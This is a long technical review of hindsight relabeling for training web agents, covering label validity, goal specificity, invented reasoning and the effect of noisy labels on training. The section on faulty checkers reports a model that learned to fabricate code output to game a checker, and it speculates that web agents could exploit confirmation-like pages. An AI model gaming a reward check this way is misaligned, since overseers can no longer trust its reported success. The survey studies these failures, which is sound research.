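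Murty (2025), in *Building the Learning-from-Interaction Pipeline for Large Language Models*, illustrates the method with an episode on a copy of Reddit. The persona was an investor active in two investing forums. At different checks, the labeler wrote three tasks: subscribe to the wallstreetbets forum and navigate to world news; find out how its founder's experience relates to investing; and find a post about the founder's lawsuit against Reddit and ask him about his experience with the platform. The grader gave all three a 1. Each label is supposed to cover the episode from the beginning, but subscribing and going to world news play no part in the other two tasks. Unlike the labels in the flight example, these don't build toward a larger goal, and the labeler seems to have made up a new purpose for each stretch of the run.

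Some labels in the published examples join unrelated actions with "and then". One asks the agent to set a profile's language to German and its time zone to Accra, and then view the search results for an art forum. Another asks it to add a hoodie and a television to a shop's catalog and then "start the process of adding a new customer", so the request includes the step where exploration happened to stop. Murty and colleagues present such labels as hierarchical and plausible by design. The labels may well describe the actions accurately, but people seem very unlikely to make such requests.

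The full collection contains 10,272 demonstrations, 4,695 from the five WebArena sites and 5,577 from 15 live websites. About a tenth have more than 20 actions. Murty and colleagues used them to train Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Training on the WebArena data raised its success rate on WebArena from 1.0 to 16.3 percent, and training on the live data raised its success rate on WebVoyager, a test on live websites, from 4.4 to 35.2 percent. GPT-4 without extra training scored 14.1 percent on WebArena and 33.5 percent on WebVoyager. These were strong results for an open model trained without human demonstrations, but they date from 2024 and early 2025. Murty later reached just over 20 percent on WebArena by training a larger model on the same data, and Ding puts the heavily engineered agents of 2024 at 50 to 65 percent.

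### New actions on old pages

Even when a label is sensible, the exploring agent didn't choose its actions to carry it out, so NNetNav replaces those actions in the training data. At every recorded page o_i in each stored run, the Llama model receives the label ĝ and chooses a new action â_i to replace the exploratory action a_i.

This removes some aimless steps. Suppose the label for the kettle run is "Find the returns policy for this kettle", and the agent scrolled down when it reached the product page. If a link to the policy was already visible, the model can replace the scroll with a click on that link, which is a better example of how to do the task.

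But nobody performs the new click. The next recorded page, o_{i+1}, is still the result of the old action:

o_i → (a_i) → o_{i+1}, while the training example for step i pairs o_i with â_i.

In the kettle run, the page after the click is the same product page, scrolled down a little. The model has to choose an action there too, and will probably click the returns link again. Each example reasonably pairs a page with a good action, but in sequence they show a click that did nothing followed by the same click. A policy that sees its earlier actions could learn that links need two clicks, or that repeating an action is normal. In their error analysis, Murty and colleagues found that agents trained on NNetNav data struggled with loops and redundant steps. That would fit this explanation, but weak agents get stuck in loops for many other reasons.

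Replacing actions also removes evidence that a label is wrong. Before the edit, an auditor could compare the label with what the agent did and notice that half the steps did nothing toward the labeled goal. After the edit, every action fits the label because the model chose it to fit, so an invented label has more support in the edited run than in the original.

For the large collection, Murty and colleagues added a step that partly avoids these problems. The Llama model attempted each labeled task twice more from the start, the grader scored all three runs, and the system kept the best one. In the new attempts, every page follows from the action before it, and the agent is given the task at the beginning. But the original run can still score highest, and the system breaks ties arbitrarily.

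A stored run also needs a final stop action, since both benchmarks require one that contains the answer to any question in the task. The system prompts the model to guess this action from the label and the last page, with the explanation "Unfortunately, we forgot to collect the final stop action from the agent". This is harmless if the labeled task is to find a price and the price is on the page. But in one published label, the task is to investigate an issue in a software project and determine its relevance to another project. An exploring agent may have reached no conclusion about that, in which case the model would have to make one up.

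### A motive for every click

Developers often train agents to write a short piece of reasoning before each action. NNetNav does this too, so its training examples have the form (r_t, a_t), a reason and an action. For a task g and context c_t, the imitation loss at one step splits into two parts:

−log p(r_t, a_t | g, c_t) = −log p(r_t | g, c_t) − log p(a_t | r_t, g, c_t).

A false motive affects both the reason the policy learns to give for a task and the action it learns to take for that reason. Suppose the labeling model explains the kettle agent's click on the returns policy with the sentence "I should check that this seller is trustworthy before buying." A policy trained on this example may produce the same sentence when asked to buy a kettle, and then open the returns policy because of that sentence.

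Recordings of people using computers contain actions but no thoughts, so a model has to add the thoughts. *UI-TARS* (2025), which describes an agent from ByteDance, at first did this by showing a model the instruction, the history and the next action, and asking it to write a thought leading up to that action. The prompt encouraged patterns such as keeping a consistent goal throughout the task and recognizing milestones. The developers found that these thoughts could match the action superficially without being a reason for it, because a model that knows the action in advance tends to justify it.

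The developers' remedy was to hide the recorded action from the model that wrote the thoughts. They gave an early version of the agent the instruction and the history, had it produce several pairs of thought and action, and kept a thought whose action matched the recorded one. A thought chosen this way has at least led a model to the right action.

In *UI-TARS*, annotators carried out existing tasks, so only the thoughts were invented. With hindsight labels, the task may be invented too, and hiding the action gives weaker protection. If a click had nothing to do with the label, a model trying to carry out the label will rarely choose it, so a long series of failures to match would be a useful warning. But with enough attempts, the model will match the click by luck, and the training data will then include a thought that justifies an unrelated click. If the model picks the recorded click with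 probability 0.05 on each attempt, the chance of at least one match in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) gives the model that writes the reasoning more freedom. The recorded action serves as a reference, and the model may choose another with sufficient justification. A later filter looks for mismatches between reasoning and action, which can arise from this freedom or from errors in the original recordings. Such a filter catches a thought about the search box attached to a click on the shopping cart, but it would not flag the sentence about the trustworthy seller, because that sentence is consistent with a click on the returns policy.

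Relabeling creates a different problem when agents write out their reasoning as they act. When Ding relabels a failed run, the training example includes a reconstruction of the agent's chain of thought. In the GitLab run, the agent filtered the issues by date because its original task had a 30-day condition, which the new task drops. If the reconstruction keeps the original reason, the policy learns to reason about a condition that isn't in the task. If it omits or replaces the reason, the policy learns a false account of why the agent applied the filter.

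### Wandering runs that contain a real task

Exploratory runs can still be useful, partly because a detour doesn't rule out a goal. In a test by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The calculation still strongly favored treating the triangle as an agent, because it was unlikely to reach such an awkward spot by accident. A run in which an agent wanders through a shop and ends with a completed order probably deserves a label.

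More importantly, a training label is valid as long as the run carries it out, even if the run was aimless. The probability of 0.25 in the kettle example concerns what caused the run, which the label doesn't have to get right. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user who may have picked a flight for its price or its departure time. "Book the 9:05 flight to Boston" is valid in either case, and would be valid if the user had picked the flight at random.

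Robot experiments provide the clearest evidence that unintended successes can teach something useful. Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot that at first never managed to close a microwave. Its failed attempts included putting a mug inside and pulling the door open, and the labeler turned these into tasks. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the success rate stayed at zero. With the extra tasks, it reached 60 percent within 60 training steps and eventually 94 percent. When the researchers shuffled the labels among groups of runs and changed nothing else, success fell to zero, so the labels had to fit the behavior. Ding makes a similar case for failed web runs, using the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers completely and correctly but fails its task by picking one just over the price limit.

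The small GPT-4o-mini experiment also offers some support on the web. The 8B model scored 7.2 percent on WebArena after training on NNetNav data, compared with 4.2 percent after training on tasks that a model had proposed from a site's landing page. It scored 6.0 percent when Murty and colleagues kept NNetNav's labels but replaced the runs with new attempts at the same tasks. Starting from a known goal therefore didn't produce better demonstrations than exploring first and editing afterwards, though the gap is small and all three scores are low. The 8B model also improved from 1.0 to 5.3 percent by training on labels and runs that it had produced and graded itself, with all of the gain on the shopping and map sites.

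The argument works best for labels that name an outcome. Someone can check "Find the returns policy for this kettle" against the last page without knowing why the agent went there. "Vet the seller before buying" adds a reason, as do labels that ask an agent to investigate something or determine its relevance. These tasks also require the agent to reach a judgment, and an aimless agent may have opened all the right pages without reaching one.

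## Labels that are true but trivial

"Open a product page" is a true label for the kettle run, but it can still harm training. Imitation training would pair every action in the run with this task, so the agent could learn to go on to read the returns policy when asked only to open a product page. The label also wastes a demonstration of how to find a returns policy, which is much rarer than a demonstration of how to open a product page.

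### Measuring how weak a goal is

A goal is weak if many trajectories satisfy it. Take a set of ordinary runs on a website, such as everything an exploring agent recorded there, and let p(g) be the share of them that fulfill the goal g. The goal's specificity in bits is

specificity(g) = −log₂ p(g).

Each additional bit halves the share of runs that fulfill the goal. "Do something on this website" carries 0 bits, because every run on the shop's website fulfills it. If 1 in 2 ordinary runs opens a product page, "Open a product page" carries 1 bit. If 1 in 1,000 finds the returns policy for this kettle, "Find the returns policy for this kettle" carries log₂ 1,000 bits, about 10.

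Adding a condition c to a goal changes its specificity as follows:

specificity(g and c) = specificity(g) − log₂ p(c | g),

where p(c | g) is the share of runs fulfilling g that also meet c. This share is at most 1, so a condition can never make a goal less specific. If 1 in 4 runs that find the returns policy also report how many days a buyer has to return the kettle, asking for the number of days adds 2 bits. It also makes the label invalid for the kettle run, because the agent stopped without reporting anything.

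A labeler should look for a specific goal that the run still carries out. Making a goal more specific does not always improve the label, since an impossible task, which no run fulfills, is infinitely specific.

### What a validity check rewards

Rewarding a labeler only for validity does not favor specific goals. The safest label for any run is then "Do something on this website", which is always valid.

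A filter can weaken the goals in a dataset even if the labeler doesn't deliberately write safe labels. Suppose each claim in a label is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and a perfect filter removes every label with a false claim. A label with one claim survives with probability 0.9, and a label with six claims survives with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If the labeler writes equal numbers of both kinds, about 63 percent of the surviving labels have one claim. Precision, the share of accepted pairs that are valid, rises to 100 percent, but the remaining goals are weaker on average than those the labeler wrote.

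Cohen and colleagues say a good description of a run should be faithful, comprehensive and relevant. A faithful description mentions only what happened, a comprehensive one includes enough for someone to re-enact the run, and a relevant one includes nothing beyond what the re-enactment needs. A validity check covers only faithfulness. When they trained the second stage of their labeler instead of only prompting it, its descriptions became more faithful but less comprehensive. Fact precision rose from 72 to 81 percent, while fact recall fell from 80 to 75 percent. The prompted version was wordier, so it included more wrong details and more right ones.

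AgentHER guards against weak goals only by instructing the labeler to match the complexity of the original task. The verifying model is given the new task and the trajectory but not the original task, so it cannot check whether the labeler complied. The human raters who accepted about 97 percent of the WebArena pairs didn't see the original task either. Ding asked them whether the trajectory was a correct and complete demonstration of the new task, and a trivial label can pass that test. The system also keeps the first label that both models approve, though it could collect several approved labels and keep the most specific.

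SynthAgent, which rewrites tasks while an agent is attempting them, encourages weak goals more explicitly. Wang and colleagues tell the rewriting model to "downscope or simplify when blocked" while keeping the task in the same general category. A search for the cheapest product and a search for any product could easily count as the same category, so part of any increase in completed tasks after rewriting may come from making possible tasks easier rather than from repairing impossible ones.

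### The restaurant without a Michelin star

One of Ding's published examples comes from ToolBench, a test in which agents call online services instead of clicking through web pages. The original task was to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open after 9 pm on Sundays and offered a vegan menu. The agent failed because the city had no Michelin-starred Italian restaurant. AgentHER changed the task to a request for the city's best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, along with its rating and opening hours.

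Both models approved the new label, with confidences of 0.83 and 0.88. According to the published rationale, the run had found an Italian restaurant with a vegan menu and a rating of at least 4.5, and had reported its hours. The new task omitted the conditions about the Michelin star and the late opening, so according to the rationale they were "satisfied vacuously".

Calling a deleted condition "vacuously true" is an odd use of the term. In logic, a statement about all members of a group is vacuously true if the group is empty. For example, "every Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou opens late" is vacuously true if Hangzhou has no such restaurants. A condition that the labeler has deleted is no longer part of the task. If deletion counted as satisfaction, a labeler could satisfy any task by removing every condition the agent failed to meet.

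Besides dropping two conditions that the run hadn't met, the labeler may have added an unsupported claim. The new label calls the restaurant the best-rated one, but a rating of at least 4.5 doesn't establish that, and the rationale includes no comparison with other restaurants.

### Useful recovery or loss of the hard part

There is a good case for relabeling this run. No agent could have found the requested restaurant, and many real users would want the search for cuisine, menu and opening hours. Ding's results also suggest that such runs are valuable. Runs that violated a constraint or were left incomplete made up about 63 percent of the WebArena failures. Relabeling them produced the largest gains, 9.6 and 11.0 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for runs that failed because of a tool error.

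There is similar evidence from outside agent training. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to follow written instructions with several constraints, such as answering in two paragraphs and using only capital letters. When a response failed, the method deleted the constraints it had missed and rewarded it as a success under the shorter instruction. Across three small models and seven tests, replaying randomly chosen failures this way beat reinforcement learning with partial credit in 20 of 21 comparisons.

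Choosing the failures more carefully helped further. Zhang and colleagues warn that a response too far from the original constraints offers little guidance on how to meet them. They therefore gave each failed response y the score

F(y) = F_div(y) + λ · F_int(y),

where F_int is the share of the original constraints that the response met, and F_div measures how uncertain the model was while writing it, which serves as a proxy for diversity. A response that met four of five constraints has an F_int of 0.8. The weight λ grows during training, so the method increasingly prefers responses that need few deletions. This selection beat random choice in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, although the score's preference for uncertain responses may account for some of that.

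These results support deleting unmet conditions, but in a setting more favorable than the restaurant example. The method keeps the original instruction in the training data and records the response as failing it. Code checks constraints such as length and format, so the labeler doesn't have to judge them. The method also doesn't have to handle long runs on websites, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

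The argument against the restaurant label is that deletion removes the conditions the agent failed to meet, which tend to be the ones it most needs to practice. For example, if agents meet a cuisine condition in 95 percent of runs and an opening-hours condition in 30 percent, deleting every unmet condition leaves the first in 95 percent of the labels and the second in only 30 percent. AgentHER writes a new request instead of deleting phrases, but both of its published examples still omit the condition the agent failed to meet. In the GitLab example, that condition was that an issue had gone 30 days without an update.

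AgentHER's preference data keeps some of the information that relabeling loses, because it includes the restaurant run as a bad response to the original request. This may teach a model not to respond that way, but it provides no example of the right response, which was to report that no such restaurant exists.

The two readings are compatible. The restaurant run is a useful demonstration of a simpler search, but a dataset made only of such demonstrations would rarely show an agent handling a difficult condition. Ding's trained models improved on test tasks that weren't relabeled, so this loss didn't cancel the benefit of relabeling. The size of the loss is unknown because Ding leaves a comparison with human-written hindsight goals to future work.

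### Counting topics, steps and words

Researchers have measured the variety of relabeled goals more often than their difficulty. Ding used a language model to convert each goal into a vector and grouped similar vectors into clusters. The 2,144 relabeled goals covered 14 of 18 clusters, compared with 11 for the 500 original goals that the agent had achieved. Three clusters appeared only among the relabeled goals: price-range comparison, cross-domain search and conditional retrieval. The conditional retrieval cluster suggests that relabeling doesn't remove every condition.

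But the relabeled set was more than four times as large, and a larger sample includes more rare clusters by chance. A cluster that contains 1 in 1,000 goals has a 39 percent chance of appearing among 500 goals and an 88 percent chance of appearing among 2,144. Ding also reports that the entropy of the goals, which measures how evenly they are spread across clusters, rose from 1.83 to 2.47, equivalent to going from about 6 equally common clusters to about 12. Sample size affects entropy less than it affects the number of clusters.

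Even so, the comparison cannot show whether relabeling removed the hard parts of tasks. The 500 original goals came from successful runs, so they are probably easier than the average task. A better test would compare each new label with the original task of the same failed run. Clustering also doesn't measure specificity well, since "Find a kettle" and "Find the cheapest kettle with free returns" would probably be in the same cluster.

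Murty and colleagues sort NNetNav's demonstrations by difficulty, but they define difficulty only by the number of actions. Demonstrations with fewer than 5 actions count as easy, those with 5 to 10 as medium, those with 10 to 20 as hard, and longer ones as very hard. Of all the demonstrations, 19 percent are easy, 48 percent medium, 23 percent hard and 10 percent very hard. Easy demonstrations make up 26 percent of those from live sites, compared with 11 percent of those from the WebArena sites.

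If an aimless agent takes 24 actions to do something that needs 3, its run still counts as very hard. NNetNav also labels a run after every fourth action, so eight of the ten labels from a 40-action episode count as hard or very hard regardless of the task they describe, unless a shorter new attempt replaces the original run. To measure variety, Murty and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the instructions by intent. It found an average of 21 intents per WebArena site and 25 per live site. Some intents were more common than others, so the variety was equivalent to about 13.5 and 16.2 equally common intents, respectively.

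On web tasks, OS-Genesis's instructions have more words than those of the baseline that proposes tasks from a site's opening page, but its runs have only about half as many steps. This may be partly because the prompt specifies tasks that an agent can complete within the current interface. On phones, the runs are about equally long, at 5.60 steps for OS-Genesis, 5.64 for the baseline and 5.31 for human data.

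A short run doesn't prove that its task was easy, since some of the baseline's extra steps may be failed attempts and detours. The shorter OS-Genesis runs also seem to have been better training data. On the 241 WebArena tasks that Sun and colleagues tested, a small Qwen model solved 10.8 percent after training on the OS-Genesis runs and 7.1 percent after training on the baseline's data, a difference of nine tasks.

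*AgentSynth* (2025), which generates computer tasks at chosen levels of difficulty, also defines difficulty mainly by the number of steps. Its level 6 tasks typically take 40 to 60 steps. A designer who builds tasks in advance can at least ask for long ones, whereas a hindsight labeler can only label what the agent did.

### Labels that contain the answer

A long, specific label can still describe an easy task, because labelers know how the run ended and can put the result into the request. Berkovitch and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to read recent news about Apple stock and clicks on an article. A model may write the label "Read the article 'X' about Apple stock", although the user couldn't have known the title before finding the article. Gemini's label for a shopping run included a headset's full product name, the four consoles it works with and its color.

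Naming the article makes the goal more specific, because fewer ordinary runs open that particular article than a recent article of any kind. But it also removes the need to decide which article is recent and relevant, so an agent trained on the pair only practices matching a title.

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates tasks for computer-using agents, reached the same conclusion by trial and error. It lists successive revisions of its guidelines for writing hard tasks. According to one, naming a step's output in the task removes the step's difficulty. A task should state the criteria and let the agent find which item meets them. By this rule, "Find a kettle that can be returned free of charge" is harder than a request for the returns policy of a named model, even though more runs may fulfill it.

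Knowledge of the run can also improve a label. Murty and colleagues point out that a model that sees only the opening page of a software-hosting site could never propose a task about a particular contributor to a particular project. A hindsight labeler can, because the agent has already visited the relevant pages. Including the contributor's name in the label helps if it specifies what the agent must investigate, but it gives away the answer if the task was to find that name.

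### Attempting the task again

A more direct way to measure difficulty is to give the task to an agent several times and count the successes. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from Meituan, calls this common practice for keeping trivial and intractable tasks out of reinforcement learning. If an agent succeeds with probability q and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is q(1 − q), which is greatest when q is one half. The variance is zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and the rewards then give the agent no basis for preferring one attempt to another.

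This pass rate counts successes among agents that have received the task, while p(g), the share used to define specificity, counts them among runs in general. The request for a named article has a low p(g) and probably a high pass rate, so it looks demanding if judged by p(g) but easy if judged by pass rate.

NNetNav graded two new attempts at each labeled task, which would give a rough pass rate, but it sorted the demonstrations by length instead. The closest thing to a measured pass rate for relabeled goals comes from *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, whose agents attempt each new task. Adding these attempts raised the share of passing runs from half to roughly 66 percent. If every failed run received one new task and the new attempts were added to the old runs, then almost all the new attempts succeeded (for example, 100 passes among 150 runs instead of 50 among 100), so the relabeled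 tasks were easy for the agent that attempted them.

Easy tasks can still help an agent that fails at everything harder, like the robot that at first never closed a microwave. Xu and colleagues keep training on the original task alongside the relabeled ones, and they judge the method by success at the original task.

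## Why label errors do not average out in training

Errors in a large dataset often cancel. If a hundred people guess the weight of a parcel and are as likely to guess too high as too low, their average will be close to the true weight. When developers relabel thousands of runs, some labeling errors cancel in the same way, but for others, a larger dataset only makes the trained model more confident in the mistake.

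The theory is simplest for a trajectory reward model. Each pair in its training data is marked valid or invalid, and some marks are wrong because the labeling system accepted a bad label or rejected a good one. The noise is random if every mark has the same chance of being wrong, and class-dependent if valid and invalid pairs have different error rates. For example, a lenient system that accepts many bad labels but rejects few good ones produces class-dependent noise. The noise is feature-dependent if the error rate also varies with the content of the pair, such as the page on which the run ended.

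Most of the labeling errors described so far seem to be feature-dependent. A labeler is more likely to write "cheapest" when the chosen product happens to be the cheapest, and more likely to invent a purpose for a run that looks like shopping.

### Random errors preserve the ranking

Let p be the true probability that a pair with certain features is valid, and let e be the rate at which random errors flip the marks. A pair ends up with the mark "valid" if it is valid and keeps its mark, or if it is invalid and the mark flips. The probability of that mark is therefore

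p̃ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With enough data, the reward model learns p̃ instead of p. At a flip rate of 20 percent, a pair with p = 0.9 gets 0.74 and a pair with p = 0.3 gets 0.38. Both scores move toward one half without crossing it. As long as e is below one half, the slope 1 − 2e is positive, so the better pair keeps the higher score.

With a flip rate of e, the noise multiplies the gap between any two pairs by 1 − 2e, so telling them apart takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples. That is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent. Relabeling is cheap enough that developers can often produce the extra examples.

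Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), worked out the class-dependent case. If the labeling system rejects valid pairs at rate ρ₊ and accepts invalid ones at rate ρ₋, then

p̃ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p + ρ₋.

The ranking again stays the same if the two rates add up to less than 1, but the cutoff moves. Suppose the system rejects 5 percent of valid pairs and accepts 40 percent of invalid ones. A model that accepts every pair with p̃ above 0.5 will accept pairs with only an 18 percent chance of being valid. Natarajan and colleagues showed that weighting mistakes on the two classes differently corrects this, which in the example has the same effect as raising the cutoff on p̃ from 0.5 to 0.675. On an artificial dataset, their methods classified over 88 percent of cases correctly after training with 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

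### Evidence that training tolerates noise

The same factor appears in reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed a common training method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A checker accepts good answers at one rate (the true positive rate) and bad answers at another (the false positive rate). The difference between them, J, equals 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. In their idealized model, the share b of bad answers changes over time as

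db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, b falls toward zero however noisy the checker is, and a smaller J only slows it down. If J is negative, the bad answers take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs with artificial errors in the rewards, learning turned into unlearning at J = 0, as predicted.

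Larger experiments can look even more reassuring. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models. In one study, researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters after flipping the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. The model scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent when trained with correct rewards.

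In the same study, a Llama model of similar size was less tolerant and collapsed at 30 percent. In another study, flipping the rewards of individual answers at a rate of 10 percent lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Some of the tolerance may come from what the models had learned before this training, since one Qwen model gained 21.4 points from completely random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about the reason.

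Gupta and Joshi also report that accepting bad answers does more harm than rejecting good ones at the same J. In an experiment with J = 0.3, a model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. The typical error in hindsight relabeling, storing an invalid pair as a success, is the more harmful kind.

### When the error depends on the run

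Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let both error rates vary with the features x of the example:

p̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) · p(x) + ρ₋(x) · (1 − p(x)).

Each kind of run now has its own slope and starting point, so a better run does not necessarily get a higher score.

Suppose a shop's website shows a green check mark and the words "Thank you" after an order, but also after someone signs up for a newsletter or saves a basket. The labeling system often labels these signups and saved baskets as orders. Other tasks, such as changing a delivery preference, leave the page looking much the same, and the system rejects some of these successes. The numbers for 1,000 pairs might be as follows.

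| Kind of pair | Pairs | Share with the mark "valid" | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, ends on a confirmation-like page | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Valid, ends on a bare page | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| All others | 850 | varies, with 2% wrong | 17 |

The average error rate is only 8.2 percent, but a reward model that fits these marks perfectly scores the invalid runs at 0.9 and the valid runs on bare pages at 0.8, so it ranks the failures higher. With ten examples of each kind, the valid runs would still score higher by chance about one time in six, but with a thousand of each, this would almost never happen.

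Training pushes each group toward its majority mark, whether or not that mark is right, so only some of the errors average out. If the model accepts every pair with a score above one half, it corrects the 20 wrong marks on bare pages, because most marks in that group are right. It can correct the 17 scattered errors in the same way. But it accepts all 50 invalid runs with confirmation-like pages, including the five that the labeling system had caught. The error rate falls from 8.2 to 5.0 percent, and all the remaining errors are invalid runs with confirmation-like pages.

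Menon and colleagues proved that feature-dependent noise leaves the best yes-or-no decisions unchanged if, for every input, valid and invalid examples have the same flip rate and this rate is below one half. The shop example violates this condition because the system mislabels 90 percent of one group. Noise that meets the condition can still change rankings. A pair with p = 0.95 and a flip rate of 40 percent gets a learned score of 0.59, while a pair with p = 0.80 and a flip rate of 5 percent gets 0.77. Both scores are still above one half, but their order is reversed, which matters when a reward model is used to choose between two attempts.

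Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved in *Label Noise* that more data cannot remove all the error caused by noisy labels. Let ε be the share of inputs for which the noisy labels give little or no information about the right answer, or point to the wrong one. With two classes, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate within ε/2 of the best possible one, however much data it has. In the shop example ε is 5 percent, so the limit is 2.5 percentage points. They also proved that training as if there were no noise comes within about ε of the best possible error rate as the data grows, so no other method can do much better without further information. A simple classifier that ignored the noise achieved the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of images that people had labeled imperfectly.

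Methods that search for wrong labels may not catch systematic errors, because similar examples get the same wrong label and none stands out. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons between trajectories and flipped 10 to 40 percent of the comparisons according to rules about their content. In some settings, a leading method for filtering out random errors performed much worse under this feature-dependent noise, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. Errors that language models made when comparing trajectories behaved similarly. But some feature-dependent noise was easy to handle. For one simulated walker, errors tied to the force of its movements did less damage than random ones.

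### When the agent can seek out the errors

In reinforcement learning, the agent produces new runs as it trains, and it can learn to produce the kind that the reward model scores incorrectly. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. With a correct checker, their small models improved from about 20 to 90 percent. The researchers then built specific errors into the checker.

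Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did systematically rejecting correct answers. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", success stalled at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. When the word was "python", success fell to 0.6 percent, because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

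The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved that range to cover only one side of the correct answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because all its errors pushed the model in the same direction.

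For a web agent, the counterpart of "python" might be any quick route to a page that says "Thank you". This is an extrapolation, because Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of faulty checkers for agents. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

### What imitation learns from a mixed label

Imitation training treats every stored pair as an example to copy and marks none as invalid, so the question is what a policy learns when runs with different behavior share a label.

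For a label g and a page s, let q(a | s, g) be the share of stored examples in which the agent takes action a. The average loss of a policy π on these examples is

−Σ_a q(a | s, g) log π(a | s, g) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π).

The entropy H(q) depends only on the data. The second term measures how far the policy is from the data, and it is zero only when π = q. The best-fitting policy therefore reproduces the shares exactly. If the examples come from several behaviors k, each with its own action probabilities π_k and a share w_k of the examples at that page, then

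π*(a | s, g) = Σ_k w_k(s, g) π_k(a | s).

For a given label, the policy is a mixture of all the behaviors the labeler assigned to that label. More runs of the same kind give a more exact estimate of each behavior's share but don't change the mixture.

Suppose 100 runs with the label "Find the returns policy for this kettle" reach the product page. In 70 of them the agent opens the policy at once, and in 30 it first scrolls around for no reason. All 100 labels may be valid, but an agent trained on these runs will scroll first 30 percent of the time if it samples its actions. If it always takes its most probable action, it will open the policy at once. With sampling, even a small chance of an aimless action at each step affects most long runs. If that chance is 10 percent, only 12 percent of 20-step runs contain no aimless actions.

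Most aimless steps are harmless, but repeated ones can trap an agent in a loop. Ding counted 363 failed WebArena runs in which the agent repeated a single action at least three times. AgentHER accepted 21.5 percent of them, or about 78, as demonstrations. Training on relabeled looping runs still improved the model by 3.4 points, compared with 9.5 points for the other runs.

Two datasets with the same error rate can train very different agents, depending on how the errors are distributed across labels. Suppose 1,000 runs are spread evenly over 100 labels, and 50 of the runs are under the wrong label. If the errors are scattered, each label's mixture contains about 5 percent wrong behavior, and an agent that follows the majority will ignore it. If the errors are concentrated on five labels, with ten wrong runs each, the agent learns only wrong behavior for those five. This is probably why Flamingo's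 more accurate labels trained a worse agent. Their errors fell under the names of objects that the agent had to lift.

### AgentHER with noisier labels

Ding trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on several versions of AgentHER's data and had people check a sample of the labels. The table shows success on 200 WebArena tasks not used in training.

| Training data | Invalid labels | Success |
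|---|---|---|
| Full AgentHER data | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| No confidence filter | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random prompts instead of hindsight labels | n/a | 20.4% |
| Successful runs only | n/a | 17.8% |

Accurate labels clearly help, but training tolerates a lot of noise. With five times the share of invalid labels, the model kept about half of its 8.7-point gain over training on the successful runs alone. With random prompts, it kept 2.6 points, or about 30 percent, although that is a difference of only five tasks out of 200.

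The mixture formula may explain this. If the prompts are random, every label has the same mixture, and the policy learns what agents typically do on a page, whatever the task. It can still learn the action format, the layout of the sites and which buttons work. Consistent with this explanation, Ding also found that training on the 3,000 failed runs without relabeling raised success from 8.2 to 13.9 percent.

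The row without a confidence filter doesn't isolate the effect of invalid labels, because removing the filter also lets in more pairs. More data alone raises success, which was 24.7 percent when AgentHER processed 2,000 failed runs and 26.5 percent when it processed 3,000. So the invalid labels may have lowered success by more than the 4.2 points in the table. But the extra runs were probably messier than the rest and might have been poor examples under any label. A cleaner experiment would keep the runs fixed and corrupt 15 percent of the labels, once at random and once with the labeler's typical mistakes.

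Two other versions had almost the same share of invalid labels but different success rates. When only one model approved the labels, 5.9 percent were invalid and the agent succeeded at 25.7 percent of tasks. When simple rules extracted the outcomes, 6.0 percent were invalid and the agent succeeded at 24.6 percent of tasks. The gap in success is consistent with the idea that the kind of error matters as well as the rate, but it is only about two tasks.

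### Relabeling the trained agent's own failures

A system that trains on its own relabeled runs might amplify its labeling errors from one round to the next. Ding tested repeated relabeling by collecting new failures from the trained model, relabeling them and retraining on all the data so far.

| Round | New failed runs | Accepted pairs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 2,144 | 26.5% |
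| 2 | 2,500 | 1,710 | 27.9% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,320 | 28.2% |

Success kept rising over the three rounds, so errors did not visibly build up. But the rise was small, and much of it may come from the amount of data. Processing 5,000 failures in a single round gave 27.2 percent success, while the first two rounds together processed 5,500 and gave 27.9 percent. AgentHER also accepted a smaller share of runs over time, falling from 71.5 to 66.0 percent, which Ding attributes to a better agent failing in ways that are harder to relabel. There are no noise figures for the later rounds. Three rounds are also a short test, especially since the first round supplied 41 percent of the final data.

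### A bound that assumes independent errors

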